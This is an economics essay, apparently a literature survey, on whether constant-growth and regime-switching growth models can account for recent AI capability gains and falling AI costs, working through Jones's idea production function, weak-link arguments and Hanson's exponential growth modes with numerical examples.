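# Can Long-Run Growth Models with Structural Breaks Fit Recent AI Capability and Cost Trends?

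## Constant growth, structural breaks and the equation behind them

Long-run growth models are small systems of equations that use labour, capital and technology to describe how output per person changes over decades and centuries. Economists judge them first by whether they reproduce the growth of income per person in the leading economies, which has been close to 2% a year for about 150 years. A structural break is a lasting change in such a series, after which the old trend no longer describes the data. AI has drawn attention to these breaks because AI systems have lately improved faster than before and the price of a system of given ability has fallen steeply. Economists disagree over whether models that fit the old record can also fit these AI trends, or whether they need an extra mechanism, above all AI that speeds up AI research.

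### The 2% record

Jones (2015), in *The Facts of Economic Growth*, traces US output per person from about $3,000 in 1870 to more than $50,000 in 2014, in 2009 dollars. That is nearly a 17-fold rise, at an average of about 2% a year. Output per person fell by almost 20% in four years during the Great Depression, but by 1939 the economy was passing its earlier peak. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, extends the chart into the 2020s with the same 2% trend line.

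The chart has a logarithmic scale, on which equal vertical distances represent equal percentage changes, so the step from $4,000 to $8,000 is as tall as the step from $32,000 to $64,000. Steady percentage growth therefore appears as a straight line, as Conversable Economist's *The Remarkable Steadiness of US Economic Growth* (2023) notes of this series, and the slope of the line is the growth rate. On an ordinary scale, the same numbers would curve upwards more and more steeply, and readers could easily mistake steady 2% growth for an acceleration.

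Growth is less steady over shorter periods. In the 2015 survey, Jones puts it at 1.76% a year from 1870 to 1929 and 2.23% from 1929 to 2007. Within the later period, it was 2.50% between 1950 and 1973 and 1.82% between 1973 and 1995. Income doubles in about 28 years at 2.50% and in about 38 at 1.82%. Jones warns against reading a rising trend into the numbers, since growth rose, fell, rose and fell again over the decades after 1950. The average over several decades has stayed constant, and a model of constant growth describes only that average.

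The 2% is part of a wider set of regularities. In 1961 Nicholas Kaldor proposed six "stylized facts" as the starting point for any theory of growth, which *The New Kaldor Facts* (Jones and Romer, 2010) lists. Output per worker and capital per worker both grow at a sustained rate. The return on capital is stable, and so are the ratio of capital to output and the shares of national income that go to labour and to capital. The sixth fact is that fast-growing countries differ appreciably in their growth rates. *Growth and the Kaldor Facts* (Herrendorf, Rogerson and Valentinyi, 2019) restates the first five more sharply. The growth rates of output and capital per worker show no trend, and neither do the return on capital, the capital-output ratio or capital's share of income. This version is the useful one here because a lasting acceleration would give the growth rate a trend.

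A balanced growth path is one on which output per person grows at a constant rate. Most growth models are built around such a path because it fits Kaldor's facts, a list of regularities in long-run growth data. The facts also show how much would have to change if AI ended this pattern. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reduces the list to two regularities, a roughly constant growth rate and a roughly constant labour share, and argues that machines able to replace labour throughout production would end both.

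Most of the 2% comes from total factor productivity (TFP), or output per unit of combined labour and capital, which economists use as a measure of technology. They cannot observe TFP directly, so they subtract the contributions of machines, hours and schooling from output growth and attribute the remainder to TFP. In Jones's survey, TFP accounts for 2.0 of the 2.5 percentage points of annual growth in output per hour in the US private business sector from 1948 to 2013. TFP growth has varied widely, from 3.2% a year in 1948–1973 to 0.8% in 1973–1990 and back to about 2.2% in 1995–2007. A productivity slowdown of two decades did not refute models with a fixed long-run rate, so a few good or bad years of TFP cannot refute them either.

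### What a break looks like

On a logarithmic chart a trend can break in three ways, and they have very different consequences.

A level shift moves the line up or down, perhaps over several years, after which the series continues at its old slope. For example, a one-off gain of 20% in income per person equals about nine years of ordinary growth at 2%, but the economy grows no faster afterward than it did before. The Depression did not produce even a level shift, since the economy returned to its old line.

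A slope break is a kink in the line, which stays straight on both sides of the date but is steeper or flatter afterwards. If annual growth rises from 2% to 3%, income is only one percent higher after a year than it would have been, but over a century it rises 19-fold instead of 7-fold.

When growth accelerates, the series curves upwards even on a logarithmic scale, and no single growth rate describes it. Very long-run history has this shape. In the data in Jones's survey, income per person in Western Europe and the United States combined grew by 0.12% a year from 1000 to 1500, 0.15% from 1500 to 1820, 1.24% from 1820 to 1900 and 1.94% from 1900 to 2006. Growth is hyperbolic when the equation behind the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. "Explosive growth" is a looser term, which Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, uses for world output growing by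 more than 30% a year.

The different shapes of break are hard to tell apart with only a few years of data, because in each case the latest points lie above the old line and the shapes differ only in what follows. A model can help because it links the shape of the break to a cause.

### Measuring AI

Three measures of AI progress matter for the comparison. One is capability per dollar, which can mean either how capable an AI system a given sum will buy or how much a given capability costs. These can move differently, since the price of last year's capability may fall sharply while the best system money can buy improves only a little.

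The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each AI model a single score, which Epoch AI estimates from the model's results on many standardised tests, or benchmarks. The index uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Combining them allows comparison over longer periods, because models eventually get close to full marks on any single benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the scale places Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and a model should score 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability.

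An AI model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human needs for the task. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025).

A time horizon is measured in minutes or hours, so steady doubling appears as a straight line on a logarithmic scale. But the measure is rough. METR (2026) describes error bars of about a factor of two in each direction, wider for recent models, and horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software work. The ECI has no natural unit. Under its formula, each added point multiplies the odds of success on a given benchmark by a constant factor, so the score already behaves somewhat like a logarithm, and its nearest equivalent to constant growth is a steady rise of so many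 points a year. But *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that modelling assumptions determine the spacing of the points, as they do in an IQ scale. Ten points at the bottom need not be the same gain in ability as ten at the top. A bend in the ECI is therefore weaker evidence of acceleration than a bend in output per person, which is measured in dollars that have a fixed meaning after adjusting for inflation.

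### The idea production function

Why should technology grow at a steady rate at all? The usual answer goes back to a model that Jones published in 1995. Its core is the idea production function, the equation that gives the speed of technological improvement from the research effort and the technology already reached. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, and Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, both start from it when they turn to AI. With S for research input, it reads:

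dA/dt = δ S^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology and dA/dt is the amount added to it per year. S is the effective quantity of research effort, human or machine, and the constant δ measures how productive that effort is. The exponent λ measures how well research scales at any one time. It is normally at most 1, because twice as many researchers duplicate some of each other's work and so make less than twice as many discoveries. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. At β = 1, a given research effort adds the same absolute amount to technology every year, however advanced it already is. At β = 3, each doubling of technology cuts that amount to a quarter.

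Growth rates are percentages, so the next step is to divide both sides by A. The growth rate g of technology is then:

g = δ S^λ A^(−β)

More research input raises growth and more accumulated technology lowers it. For growth to stay constant the two forces have to cancel. If S grows at the rate g_S, the first pushes g up by λ g_S a year in proportional terms and the second pulls it down by β g. Setting the two equal gives the balanced rate:

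g = λ g_S / β

This formula does not contain δ or the level of research input. In the long run, the pace of technological improvement depends on research input only through its growth. A country that increases its number of scientists tenfold will have better technology than it would otherwise have had, but that technology will not keep improving any faster unless the number of scientists keeps growing.

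The balanced rate is also stable. If g rises above it, ideas become harder to find faster than research effort grows, and g falls back. The reverse happens when g is below the balanced rate. This stability makes the model fit well with a century and a half in which growth kept returning to about 2%. It also explains why growth didn't speed up over that period even though the number of researchers grew enormously.

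### Three illustrative cases

The illustrative numbers below assume that λ = 1, β = 3 and research input grows by 6% a year, which makes the balanced rate 2%. Trammell and Korinek also use a ratio of one third between λ and β, which they take from work by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. All rates are continuously compounded, and output per person grows at the same rate as technology.

**A one-time jump in research input.** Suppose research input rises tenfold overnight, say because a machine that does a researcher's work suddenly costs a tenth as much, and then keeps growing at 6% a year. With λ = 1, growth also rises tenfold, from 2% to 20%. Growth then slows because technology is advancing quickly and each advance makes the next harder to find. The drag from β is ten times as strong at 20% growth as at 2%. Growth falls to about 6% after 5 years, 4% after 10 and 2.7% after 20, as it returns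 towards 2%.

Technology ends up about 2.15 times as high as on the old path. On a balanced path, A^β is proportional to S^λ, so ten times the research input supports 10^(1/3) times the technology. This gain equals about 38 years of ordinary growth, and most of it arrives within the first two decades. The level shift in research input therefore produces a level shift in technology, with a burst of very fast growth during the transition.

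The length of the burst matters for claims about a coming boom. AEI's *Transformative Growth with AI Is Likely Explosive Growth Is Science Fiction* quotes the economist Matt Clancy as saying that ten years of 20% growth would bring about 90 years of progress at the usual 2%. In the example, growth also starts at 20% but begins to fade immediately, so the first ten years bring about 37 years' worth of progress.

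**Faster growth of research input.** Suppose instead that research input does not jump, but its growth rate rises permanently from 6% to 12% a year. Under the formula, long-run growth doubles to 4%, and this time the increase lasts. This is a slope break, but it would take a long time to detect because growth rises slowly, reaching only 2.6% after 5 years and 3.1% after 10. The table compares the two cases.

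| Years after the change | Growth after a tenfold jump | Technology relative to old path | Growth with input rising 12% a year | Technology relative to old path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 1.00 | 2.0% | 1.00 |
| 5 | 6.0% | 1.49 | 2.6% | 1.01 |
| 10 | 4.0% | 1.72 | 3.1% | 1.06 |
| 20 | 2.7% | 1.94 | 3.7% | 1.22 |
| 50 | 2.1% | 2.12 | 4.0% | 2.16 |
| 100 | 2.0% | 2.15 | 4.0% | 5.87 |

The economy with the jump is ahead for the first 49 years. After that, the economy with the slope break is ahead, and its lead keeps growing. Someone who looked only at the first decade would misidentify which economy's long-run growth had changed.

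The condition for the slope break is severe, since research input has to keep growing at the new pace. The number of human researchers could hardly grow 12% a year for long, because the population limits it. Machines might sustain that pace for a while. Trammell and Korinek estimate that, if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world, and that this capacity has doubled about every ten months for six years. They therefore expect automated research to bring a period of rapid growth. But they consider it temporary if only research is automated and β exceeds λ, because building ever more chips would eventually require a growing supply of human labor.

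**Research input that rises with technology.** So far research input has come from outside the equation. Suppose instead that better technology itself enlarges it, so that S is proportional to A^η, where η is an elasticity: a technology level 1% higher brings η% more research input. Putting this into the growth equation gives:

g ∝ X^λ A^(λη−β)

X stands for the outside inputs that remain, such as human researchers or a given stock of chips. With X constant, the path of growth depends on the sign of λη − β. If it is negative, technology still makes further progress harder on balance, and growth fades toward zero. If it is zero, growth continues at a constant rate. If λη exceeds β, which is the explosion condition, every advance raises the growth rate, and growth accelerates. Cunningham and colleagues call this result self-sustaining acceleration and state the same condition as a total elasticity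 greater than one. This elasticity adds up all the routes by which technology affects the flow of new technology, and in the notation used here it equals 1 − β + λη.

The value of η depends on how technology turns into research effort. In Ord's version for AI software, research labour is computing power multiplied by how efficiently software uses it. If computing power is constant, doubling software efficiency doubles the number of virtual researchers, so η = 1. Trammell and Korinek also get η = 1, but in their version technology raises output, the extra output funds more capital, and capital does the research. At the illustrative λ = 1 and β = 3, an η of 1 is far too small for an explosion.

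A feedback loop too weak to cause an explosion still raises long-run growth. If outside inputs grow at the rate g_X, the balanced rate becomes λ g_X / (β − λη). With outside inputs growing at 6%, an η of 1 raises long-run growth from 2% to 3%, and an η of 2 would raise it to 6%. Trammell and Korinek derive the η = 1 result for automated research: long-run growth rises from one third to one half of the population growth rate. A weak feedback loop can therefore also produce a slope break. Automating research does not by itself imply an explosion, contrary to I. J. Good's 1965 argument that a machine able to design better machines must set one off.

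Above the threshold the arithmetic becomes violent. With outside inputs constant, the growth rate itself rises at the proportional rate (λη − β) g, and the equation reaches infinity after

1 / ((λη − β) g₀) years,

where g₀ is the growth rate at the start. Take an excess of λη over β of 0.2. A technology that already grows by 100% a year, which means it doubles about every eight months, gets there in 5 years. One that grows by 2% a year needs 250. The same feedback would be a matter of urgency in a fast-moving field and an academic curiosity in the economy at large.

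In the fast version, the accelerating technology reaches 3.05 times its initial level after one year, compared with 2.72 times under constant growth at 100%. Given the error bars on AI measures, one year of data could not distinguish even this version from constant growth. After four years, the multiples are 3,125 and 55.

Ord treats the infinity as a sign that something outside the model must take over before that date: the feedback meets a physical limit, or the curve turns out to be the lower part of an S. He also shows that the growth rate can rise without limit while the level of technology, A, stays finite at every date. This happens if dA/dt is proportional to A log A instead of the power of A in the standard equation. So an accelerating series is not enough to establish a hyperbola, and the predicted date of an explosion depends a good deal on the choice of formula.

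### How far the numbers depend on λ and β

The tenfold jump lifted growth to 20% because λ was 1. Historical data do not settle whether that value is right. Trammell and Korinek note that Bloom and colleagues can estimate the ratio λ/β but cannot tell whether both numbers are high or both low. If λ = 1/3 and β = 1, the ratio is still one third, so balanced growth is still 2% and a tenfold jump in research input still eventually leaves technology 2.15 times as high as it would otherwise have been. But growth rises only to 4.3% and then falls back slowly, to about 3.6% after 10 years and 3.1% after 20. An observer in year 20 could reasonably but wrongly conclude that the trend had broken for good.

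Some growth theorists would expect even less from adding researchers. If research consists of experiments that have to run one after another, there is a ceiling on how fast technology can grow, and extra researchers do little once growth is near it. Trammell and Korinek describe models of this type, in which growth stays constant for reasons unrelated to ideas becoming harder to find. They add that AI might raise the ceiling, since large connected systems may divide up research better than separate human brains do. There is no evidence yet on how much AI might raise it.

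### From the price of AI to the growth rate

AI enters the equation mainly through S. When capability per dollar rises, a laboratory with a fixed budget can buy more machine research, so falling AI prices raise research input. If the price of a given capability falls steeply once and then settles, research input jumps. The constant-growth model can account for this as a burst of growth followed by a return to the old rate on a higher path. Growth stays higher only if the price keeps falling, so that research input keeps growing faster than it used to, or if there is a feedback loop in which cheaper and better AI produces the next improvement. The size of a price fall is not enough to tell which of these cases applies.

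A continuing fall is not automatically a break either. At 6% a year, research input grows tenfold every 38 years, so the steady trend in the example is much the same as one tenfold jump per generation. Jones similarly suggests that electricity, engines, semiconductors and the internet may have kept growth from slowing, and that AI may be the latest great idea to hold it at 2% for a while longer. He calls this the pessimistic view and presents it only as a possibility.

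The history of computing suggests that a technology's price alone is a poor guide to economic growth. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes Jones's observation that a desktop machine now has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s. That is growth of about 37% a year over half a century. If computing power had been the only research input, the balanced-growth formula with a ratio of one third would have implied economic growth of around 12% a year. Actual growth stayed near 2%, because researchers and firms also needed many other things whose supply did not grow nearly as fast.

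## The case that growth returns to its old rate

### Growth that failed to speed up

The first models in which research drives technology left out the tendency of ideas to become harder to find. They set β to zero in the idea production function, so the growth rate depends on the amount of research, not on how fast that amount rises. Doubling the number of researchers in such a model permanently raises the growth rate. If the number keeps rising, so does the growth rate. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) quotes the economist Steven Bond-Smith's remark that output then becomes infinite at a finite date.

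Charles Jones compared this prediction with the US record in two 1995 papers. The number of scientists and engineers working in research and development had risen about fivefold between 1950 and the late 1980s. Other supposed drivers of growth, such as schooling, had also risen and stayed high, but the growth rate had not risen with them. Either these factors have no lasting effect on the growth rate, or other lasting changes happened to cancel their effects for decades. Jones thought such a coincidence implausible and concluded that the models were wrong.

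He fixed this by letting β exceed zero, which gives the constant-growth model of the previous section. The 1995 evidence rules out a β of zero but does not show how large β is. Its size determines how much extra research the economy needs to keep growing at 2%.

### How fast ideas become harder to find

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb measured research productivity by dividing a technology's growth rate by the number of researchers working on it. According to a passage from the paper quoted by the Foundation for American Innovation, research productivity halves every 13 years for the US economy as a whole, so the country must double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth constant. In the paper's most famous result, the number of transistors on a computer chip kept doubling about every two years (Moore's law), but by the mid-2010s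 each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

These figures imply values of β, which, if λ is 1, equals the rate at which research productivity falls divided by the growth rate of the technology. Research productivity that halves every 13 years falls by 5.3% a year. Dividing that by growth of a little under 2% gives a β of about 3, the value that *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) also uses. For chips, research productivity fell 18-fold over some 43 years, or 6.7% a year, while transistor counts grew by about 35% a year, so β is only about 0.2.

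At the whole economy's β of 3, each doubling of technology multiplies the research needed for the same growth rate by eight, whereas at the chip industry's β of 0.2 it adds only 15%. Research productivity fell slightly faster in chips than in the whole economy, but chips improved so quickly that each step added little difficulty. The economy's β may be a poor guide to AI, because AI software may behave more like chips. A β of 0.2 is well below the threshold under which growth explodes, if better technology enlarges research input in proportion. The best reply is that, as with computing power, very fast progress in one technology need not raise the growth of living standards.

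### Why electricity left no kink

If research effort must double every 13 years to keep growth at 2%, a great invention can matter enormously and still leave the growth rate unchanged. This fits Jones's suggestion that past inventions kept growth from falling. In a passage reproduced in Money.it's *Perché l'impatto dell'AI sulla crescita economica sarà molto limitato?*, he adds that many of these inventions also automated part of the work of finding new ideas. Research was therefore partly automated before AI, apparently without any change in long-run growth.

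Inventions are also hard to see in growth data because they spread slowly. According to AEI, electrification began in the 1890s, electricity overtook steam around 1920, and the transition ended in the 1940s. Suppose that each great invention adds 50% to output, spread evenly over 50 years, and that a new one begins every 25 years. Each adds about 0.8 percentage points to annual growth. Two are always spreading at once, so the economy grows by about 1.6% a year, which is a straight line on a logarithmic chart. Electricity would not stand out on that chart, even though growth would have been half as fast without it for 25 years or more. AI would bend the line only if it were larger than earlier inventions or spread more quickly.

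This account is weak in that nobody can observe how the economy would have grown without electricity. It also has large forces cancelling out, which can look like the coincidence that Jones rejected in 1995. His model does at least give a reason for the cancelling, since each advance makes the next one harder.

On this reasoning, long-run growth may be even lower than 2%. Jones argues in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* that rising education, better allocation of talent and other resources, and a growing share of people in research have held US growth well above its long-run rate for more than 50 years. None of these improvements can continue indefinitely. If research effort eventually grows only as fast as the population, at 1% a year, the balanced-growth formula with λ = 1 and β = 3 gives growth of 0.33% a year.

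### The arithmetic of weak links

Even if ideas become harder to find, growth might not return to its old rate, because machines might supply research effort far faster than any population could. If all research input kept doubling every ten months, as Trammell and Korinek estimate the capacity for virtual researchers has done, the same formula would give growth of nearly 28% a year. Anyone who expects the old rate to return has to explain why machine effort would not count fully as research input.

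The explanation is weak links, which are tasks that other tasks cannot easily replace, so the slowest of them limit total output. Jones gives the example of the iPhone, which needs design, manufacturing, marketing and retail to succeed. Failure at any one of these destroys much of its value. He used the same idea in *The Weak Link Theory of Economic Development* (2007) to explain why the richest countries are more than 50 times richer than the poorest. Aghion, Jones and Jones applied similar reasoning to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2018), suggesting that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on what is essential and hard to improve.

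The standard way to write this down combines the output Y_i of each task i into total output Y:

Y = [ Σ α_i Y_i^((σ−1)/σ) ]^(σ/(σ−1))

The weights α_i reflect how much each task matters. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily users shift between tasks when relative prices change. If one task becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, its use rises by σ% relative to the other. Because σ is constant, the formula is called the constant-elasticity function.

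Take an economy in which tasks that account for half of all costs become free while the quantity of every other task stays the same. With σ = 0.5 the exponents become −1, and if both groups start at an output of 1, the formula is simply

Y = 1 / (0.5/Y_1 + 0.5/Y_2)

As Y_1 goes to infinity the first term vanishes and Y rises from 1 to 2. Output doubles and stops there. With σ = 1 the formula turns into Y = Y_1^0.5 × Y_2^0.5, and output rises without limit. In general, if the free tasks made up a share s of costs, output rises by a factor of

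(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

for any σ below one. The table applies the full formula to the case where s is one half.

| Output of the improved half of tasks | Total output, σ = 0.3 | Total output, σ = 0.5 | Total output, σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times as much | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.41 |
| 10 times as much | 1.34 | 1.82 | 3.16 |
| 100 times as much | 1.35 | 1.98 | 10 |
| Unlimited | 1.35 | 2.00 | No limit |

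At σ = 0.3, doubling productivity in half of the tasks delivers most of the gain that infinite productivity in those tasks would. Jones and Tonetti apply the formula to AI. Software accounts for about 2% of US output, so infinitely productive software would add less than 1% to output. They estimate that work a person could do remotely at a computer makes up a third of the economy, and unlimited output of all that work would add less than a fifth.

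These estimates are low because they assume everyone stays at the same tasks. If the people and machines released from the free half of tasks could all move to the other half and work equally well there, output of the remaining tasks would double, and total output at σ = 0.3 would rise 2.7-fold instead of 1.35-fold. Output would still have a ceiling, but it would be twice as high. How close the economy gets to that ceiling depends on how well displaced programmers can do the remaining work.

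All of this requires σ to be below one, and the evidence for that is fairly good. Economists who estimate how easily capital substitutes for labour almost always find values under one. Jones and Tonetti base their value of 0.3 on a survey of such estimates, and they argue that the true σ between tasks should be lower still, because the usual estimates also reflect firms' decisions to automate. Computers' share of income is a more direct check. If σ exceeded one, that share would have risen as computing got cheaper. In US business it rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the boom of the late 1990s but has since fallen to 3.0%, even though a chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s.

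### Machines improve faster than people

Jones and Tonetti then ask how much of past growth came from automation. In their model, production requires a fixed list of tasks, and firms assign each task to people or machines, whichever is cheaper. Automation means switching a task from people to machines. Most of the data come from national accounts, for US private business from 1950 to 2023 and for several separate industries. The accounts don't show which tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti had a ChatGPT research tool list a hundred or more essential tasks in each sector and judge how far firms had automated them at different dates. By these estimates, the automated share of tasks in private business rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023, so the share left to people shrank by about 1.7% a year.

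The switch itself adds nothing to productivity. A firm automates a task at the moment when the machine becomes as cheap as the worker, and at that moment the cost is the same either way. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine goes on improving and the worker hardly does. In the model, TFP growth is therefore

baseline growth + capital's share of income × the gap between machine and human productivity growth

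where the baseline covers people getting better at their tasks and every other source of improvement. Technology that makes labour more effective grew by 2.3% a year. Automation concentrates workers on fewer tasks, and at σ = 0.3 this alone accounts for 1.7/0.7, or 2.4 points. That leaves −0.1 for the baseline. Since TFP grew by 1.2% a year on the official measure, which gives lower figures than the labour-augmenting measure in Jones's 2015 survey, and capital received 35% of income, machines must have improved at least 3.6 points a year faster than people did. In the computer industry the gap was at least 9.5 points.

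In the main experiment, machines improve exactly as they did historically but never take over a task that people still did in 1950. At least 87% of TFP growth from 1950 to 2023 then disappears. The machines' tasks become so cheap that they shrink to almost nothing as a share of costs, so further improvement in them hardly matters. Likewise, if AI became ever better and cheaper at a fixed list of tasks, its contribution to growth would fade, since lasting growth requires that new tasks keep being automated.

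The exact numbers are not very reliable. If the true automation rate was half of what ChatGPT reported, the minimum gap drops from 3.6 points to 0.1. In their January 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti used σ = 0.5 and reported a gap of 6.2 points, with the 1950 freeze eliminating 134% of TFP growth. They also called the ChatGPT measure the weak link in their results. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk the two gave in February, puts automation's share of past growth at "around half". The 87% figure comes from their preliminary March draft, and they have since issued a newer version through the National Bureau of Economic Research.

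### What the model projects for AI

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add an idea production function with λ = 1 and β = 3 and let automation speed up research as well as production. Automation then leads to more ideas, which lead to further automation. They run the model twice.

In the first run, AI continues the pattern of private business since 1950. Growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than on the old trend. This result has changed less than the accounting behind it. The income gain was 19% in the January draft and 15% when Jones showed it in May.

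The second run assumes that machines in every industry improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% by 2030, approaches 10% by 2040 and becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. In the May 2026 slides, growth reaches 13% in the run labelled "Moore's Law Everywhere". But this simulated economy starts out growing by 4.2% a year, about twice the actual pace, so it is better read as a thought experiment than as a fit to the data.

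Even the first run does not return to the old rate. Its long-run outcome depends on the last few percent of tasks:

| Tasks that machines can never do | Eventual growth |
|---|---|
| None | Explosive |
| A share that shrinks towards zero but never reaches it | 19% a year |
| 3% of tasks | 0.5% a year, the assumed rate at which people improve |

The 19% comes from a feedback measure that works like λη/β in the previous section, with growth exploding when the measure exceeds one. The model puts it at 0.95, and the balanced growth rate is 0.95/(1 − 0.95) times population growth of 1%. Growth would be 9% at 0.90 and 4% at 0.80, so the 19% is hardly a forecast. But no row of the table gives 2%. The three paths also look the same for the next 75 years, so growth statistics from that period could not distinguish them. The model supports a weaker claim than the usual one, that growth stays near its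 old rate for decades and its path after that is unknown. Other economists who accept rapid AI progress also limit their claims to the medium term. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, call growth above 10% extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years.

### If every task can be automated

People are a weak link in growth only while some tasks still need them. If machines can do every task, including research, growth no longer depends on slowly improving people. Jones has made this point for years, and AEI quotes his conclusion that growth explodes once capital replaces all labour in producing both goods and ideas. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement between the two groups to weak links. Yet both accept that full automation would remove the human weak links, and they differ mainly over how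 long that would take.

Defenders reply that the last tasks take a very long time to automate. People still did 19% of tasks in private business in 2023. At the historical rate of 1.7% a year, that share would take 41 years to halve and 79 years to reach 5%. Even at the computer industry's rate of 4.2%, it would take 32 years to reach 5%. A 5% share would still limit output. With σ = 0.3, perfect and unlimited automation of the other 95% would multiply output by only 3.6 if nobody changed jobs. Jones and Tonetti expect that for decades people will still help confused dementia patients through the night, rewire old buildings and run kindergarten classes. In research, Jones notes, a computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but a person still decides which matrix to invert. His example of a slow last step is the self-driving car, which is still spreading more than 20 years after driverless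 vehicles finished a 2005 desert race organised by the US defence research agency DARPA. Automatic machines took nearly a century to replace hand-operated telephone switchboards, according to AEI.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) rejects this use of history. It argues that earlier machines each did one job, so firms had to automate task by task, whereas AI systems now carry what they learn from one task to another. It predicts human-level general-purpose robots by about 2030 and growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. Weak links such as energy would remain, but few would be human. The post also points out that the data series in the Jones and Tonetti study end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from recent AI.

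In the model, as long as capital's share of income is stable, output per person grows at the baseline rate plus x/(1−σ), where x is the yearly rate at which firms automate the tasks still left to people and σ is the elasticity. At σ = 0.3, the historical 1.7% gives growth of 2.3%, an x of 7% would give 10%, and an x of 21%, which halves the remaining human tasks every three years or so, would give 30%. Raising σ from 0.3 to 0.5 multiplies the effect of automation by only 1.4. Bayesian Investor is therefore right that the speed of automation matters more than the elasticity, but the case has better evidence on the elasticity than on the speed.

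History favours Jones and Tonetti on speed, but only as long as AI automates work the way earlier machines did. The evidence for a change still comes mostly from software. Bayesian Investor relies on METR's rising time horizons and claims that the pattern extends to physical work. Yet those horizons are far shorter even for visual computer use than for software, and neither involves a robot. In the Jones and Tonetti data, the automation rate has climbed above 4% a year in the software industry but has slowed slightly since 2000 in private business as a whole.

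## The case that growth moves through separate regimes

The 2% growth record begins in 1870, and the automation data of Jones and Tonetti begin in 1950. Projecting either record forward assumes that growth will follow the same pattern over the coming century. Some economists instead divide the past into a few regimes, each with its own steady pattern of growth, and treat the changes between them as structural breaks. In such a model, 150 years of steady growth are weak evidence against another break, and AI is an obvious candidate for causing one.

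### Two million years in a few exponentials

Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) fits a model of this kind to all of human history. He revised the paper until December 2000, and most figures here are from the May 2000 version. His data are 54 estimates of world product, the total output of everyone alive, from two million BC to 2000. Only the estimates for the last century or two rest on economic statistics. For earlier dates, the economic historian Brad De Long had inferred output from population, reasoning that most people lived close to subsistence, so more output meant more people. Hanson replaced De Long's oldest figures with two newer population estimates of about 10,000 people in two million BC and half a million in 750,000 BC.

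His first model adds up exponentials:

Y(t) = c_1 2^(t/D_1) + c_2 2^(t/D_2) + …

Each term is one growth mode, where c is its size at the starting date and D is its doubling time. The growth rate of the total is the average of the modes' growth rates, weighted by their shares of output. A fast mode that starts very small therefore has no visible effect for a long time, then overtakes the slow one and largely determines the total's growth rate. With four terms the average error is 1.8%, compared with 10% for the best-fitting hyperbola, which represents the continuous acceleration other researchers see in the same history. But the sum has eight adjustable constants and the hyperbola has three, so the sum should fit better. One commenter on *Does economic history point toward a singularity?* complains that hardly anyone in this literature, including Hanson, measures quality of fit systematically.

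Three of the four terms have natural names: hunting, farming and industry. The other one doubles every 58 years, dominates from 1730 to 1903 and corresponds to nothing in particular. It seems to be there only because a plain sum switches from farming to industry faster than the data do. Hanson therefore combined the modes with the constant-elasticity function instead, in a form without weights:

C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

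Here x is the old mode, y is the new one, and a controls how sharply the first gives way to the second. When a = 1, the formula is the sum of x and y. When a is very large, output follows the larger mode and the switch is instant. As a approaches zero, the transition takes many doublings. With three modes and two values of a, the model again has eight constants, and its total squared error is 8.5% smaller.

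| Mode | Doubling time, plain sum | Doubling time, constant elasticity | Begins to dominate, constant elasticity | Sharpness a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | – |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years | 4856 BC | 2.4 |
| Unnamed | 58 years | – | – | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years | 2020 | 0.094 |

With these values, farming's weight in the growth rate rises from 10% to 90% in about 2,400 years, or fewer than three of farming's doubling times. Industry's weight takes about 430 years to rise by the same amount, or 68 of industry's doubling times, and reaches 90% only around 2230. Hanson's explanation for the difference is that farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour, whereas better farming freed workers for industry and industry supplied farms with machines.

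The sign of a matters because a regime model can deliver an acceleration only if the old way of producing does not hold back the new one. If a were negative, the slower mode would be a bottleneck. An elasticity of substitution of 0.3 corresponds to an a of about −2.3, while the fitted value for industry, 0.094, is barely positive. The two numbers are not quite comparable, because one describes tasks and the other modes.

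The fitted doubling time for hunting depends almost entirely on two prehistoric population figures. Growth from 10,000 people to half a million over 1.25 million years means one doubling every 221,000 years. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, calls estimates from that far back especially conjectural. Both fits have also since overestimated growth. From 2000 to 2019, the plain sum implies that world product grew about 2.4-fold and the constant-elasticity version implies 2.7-fold, but it actually doubled, according to Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*.

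### Extrapolating to the next mode

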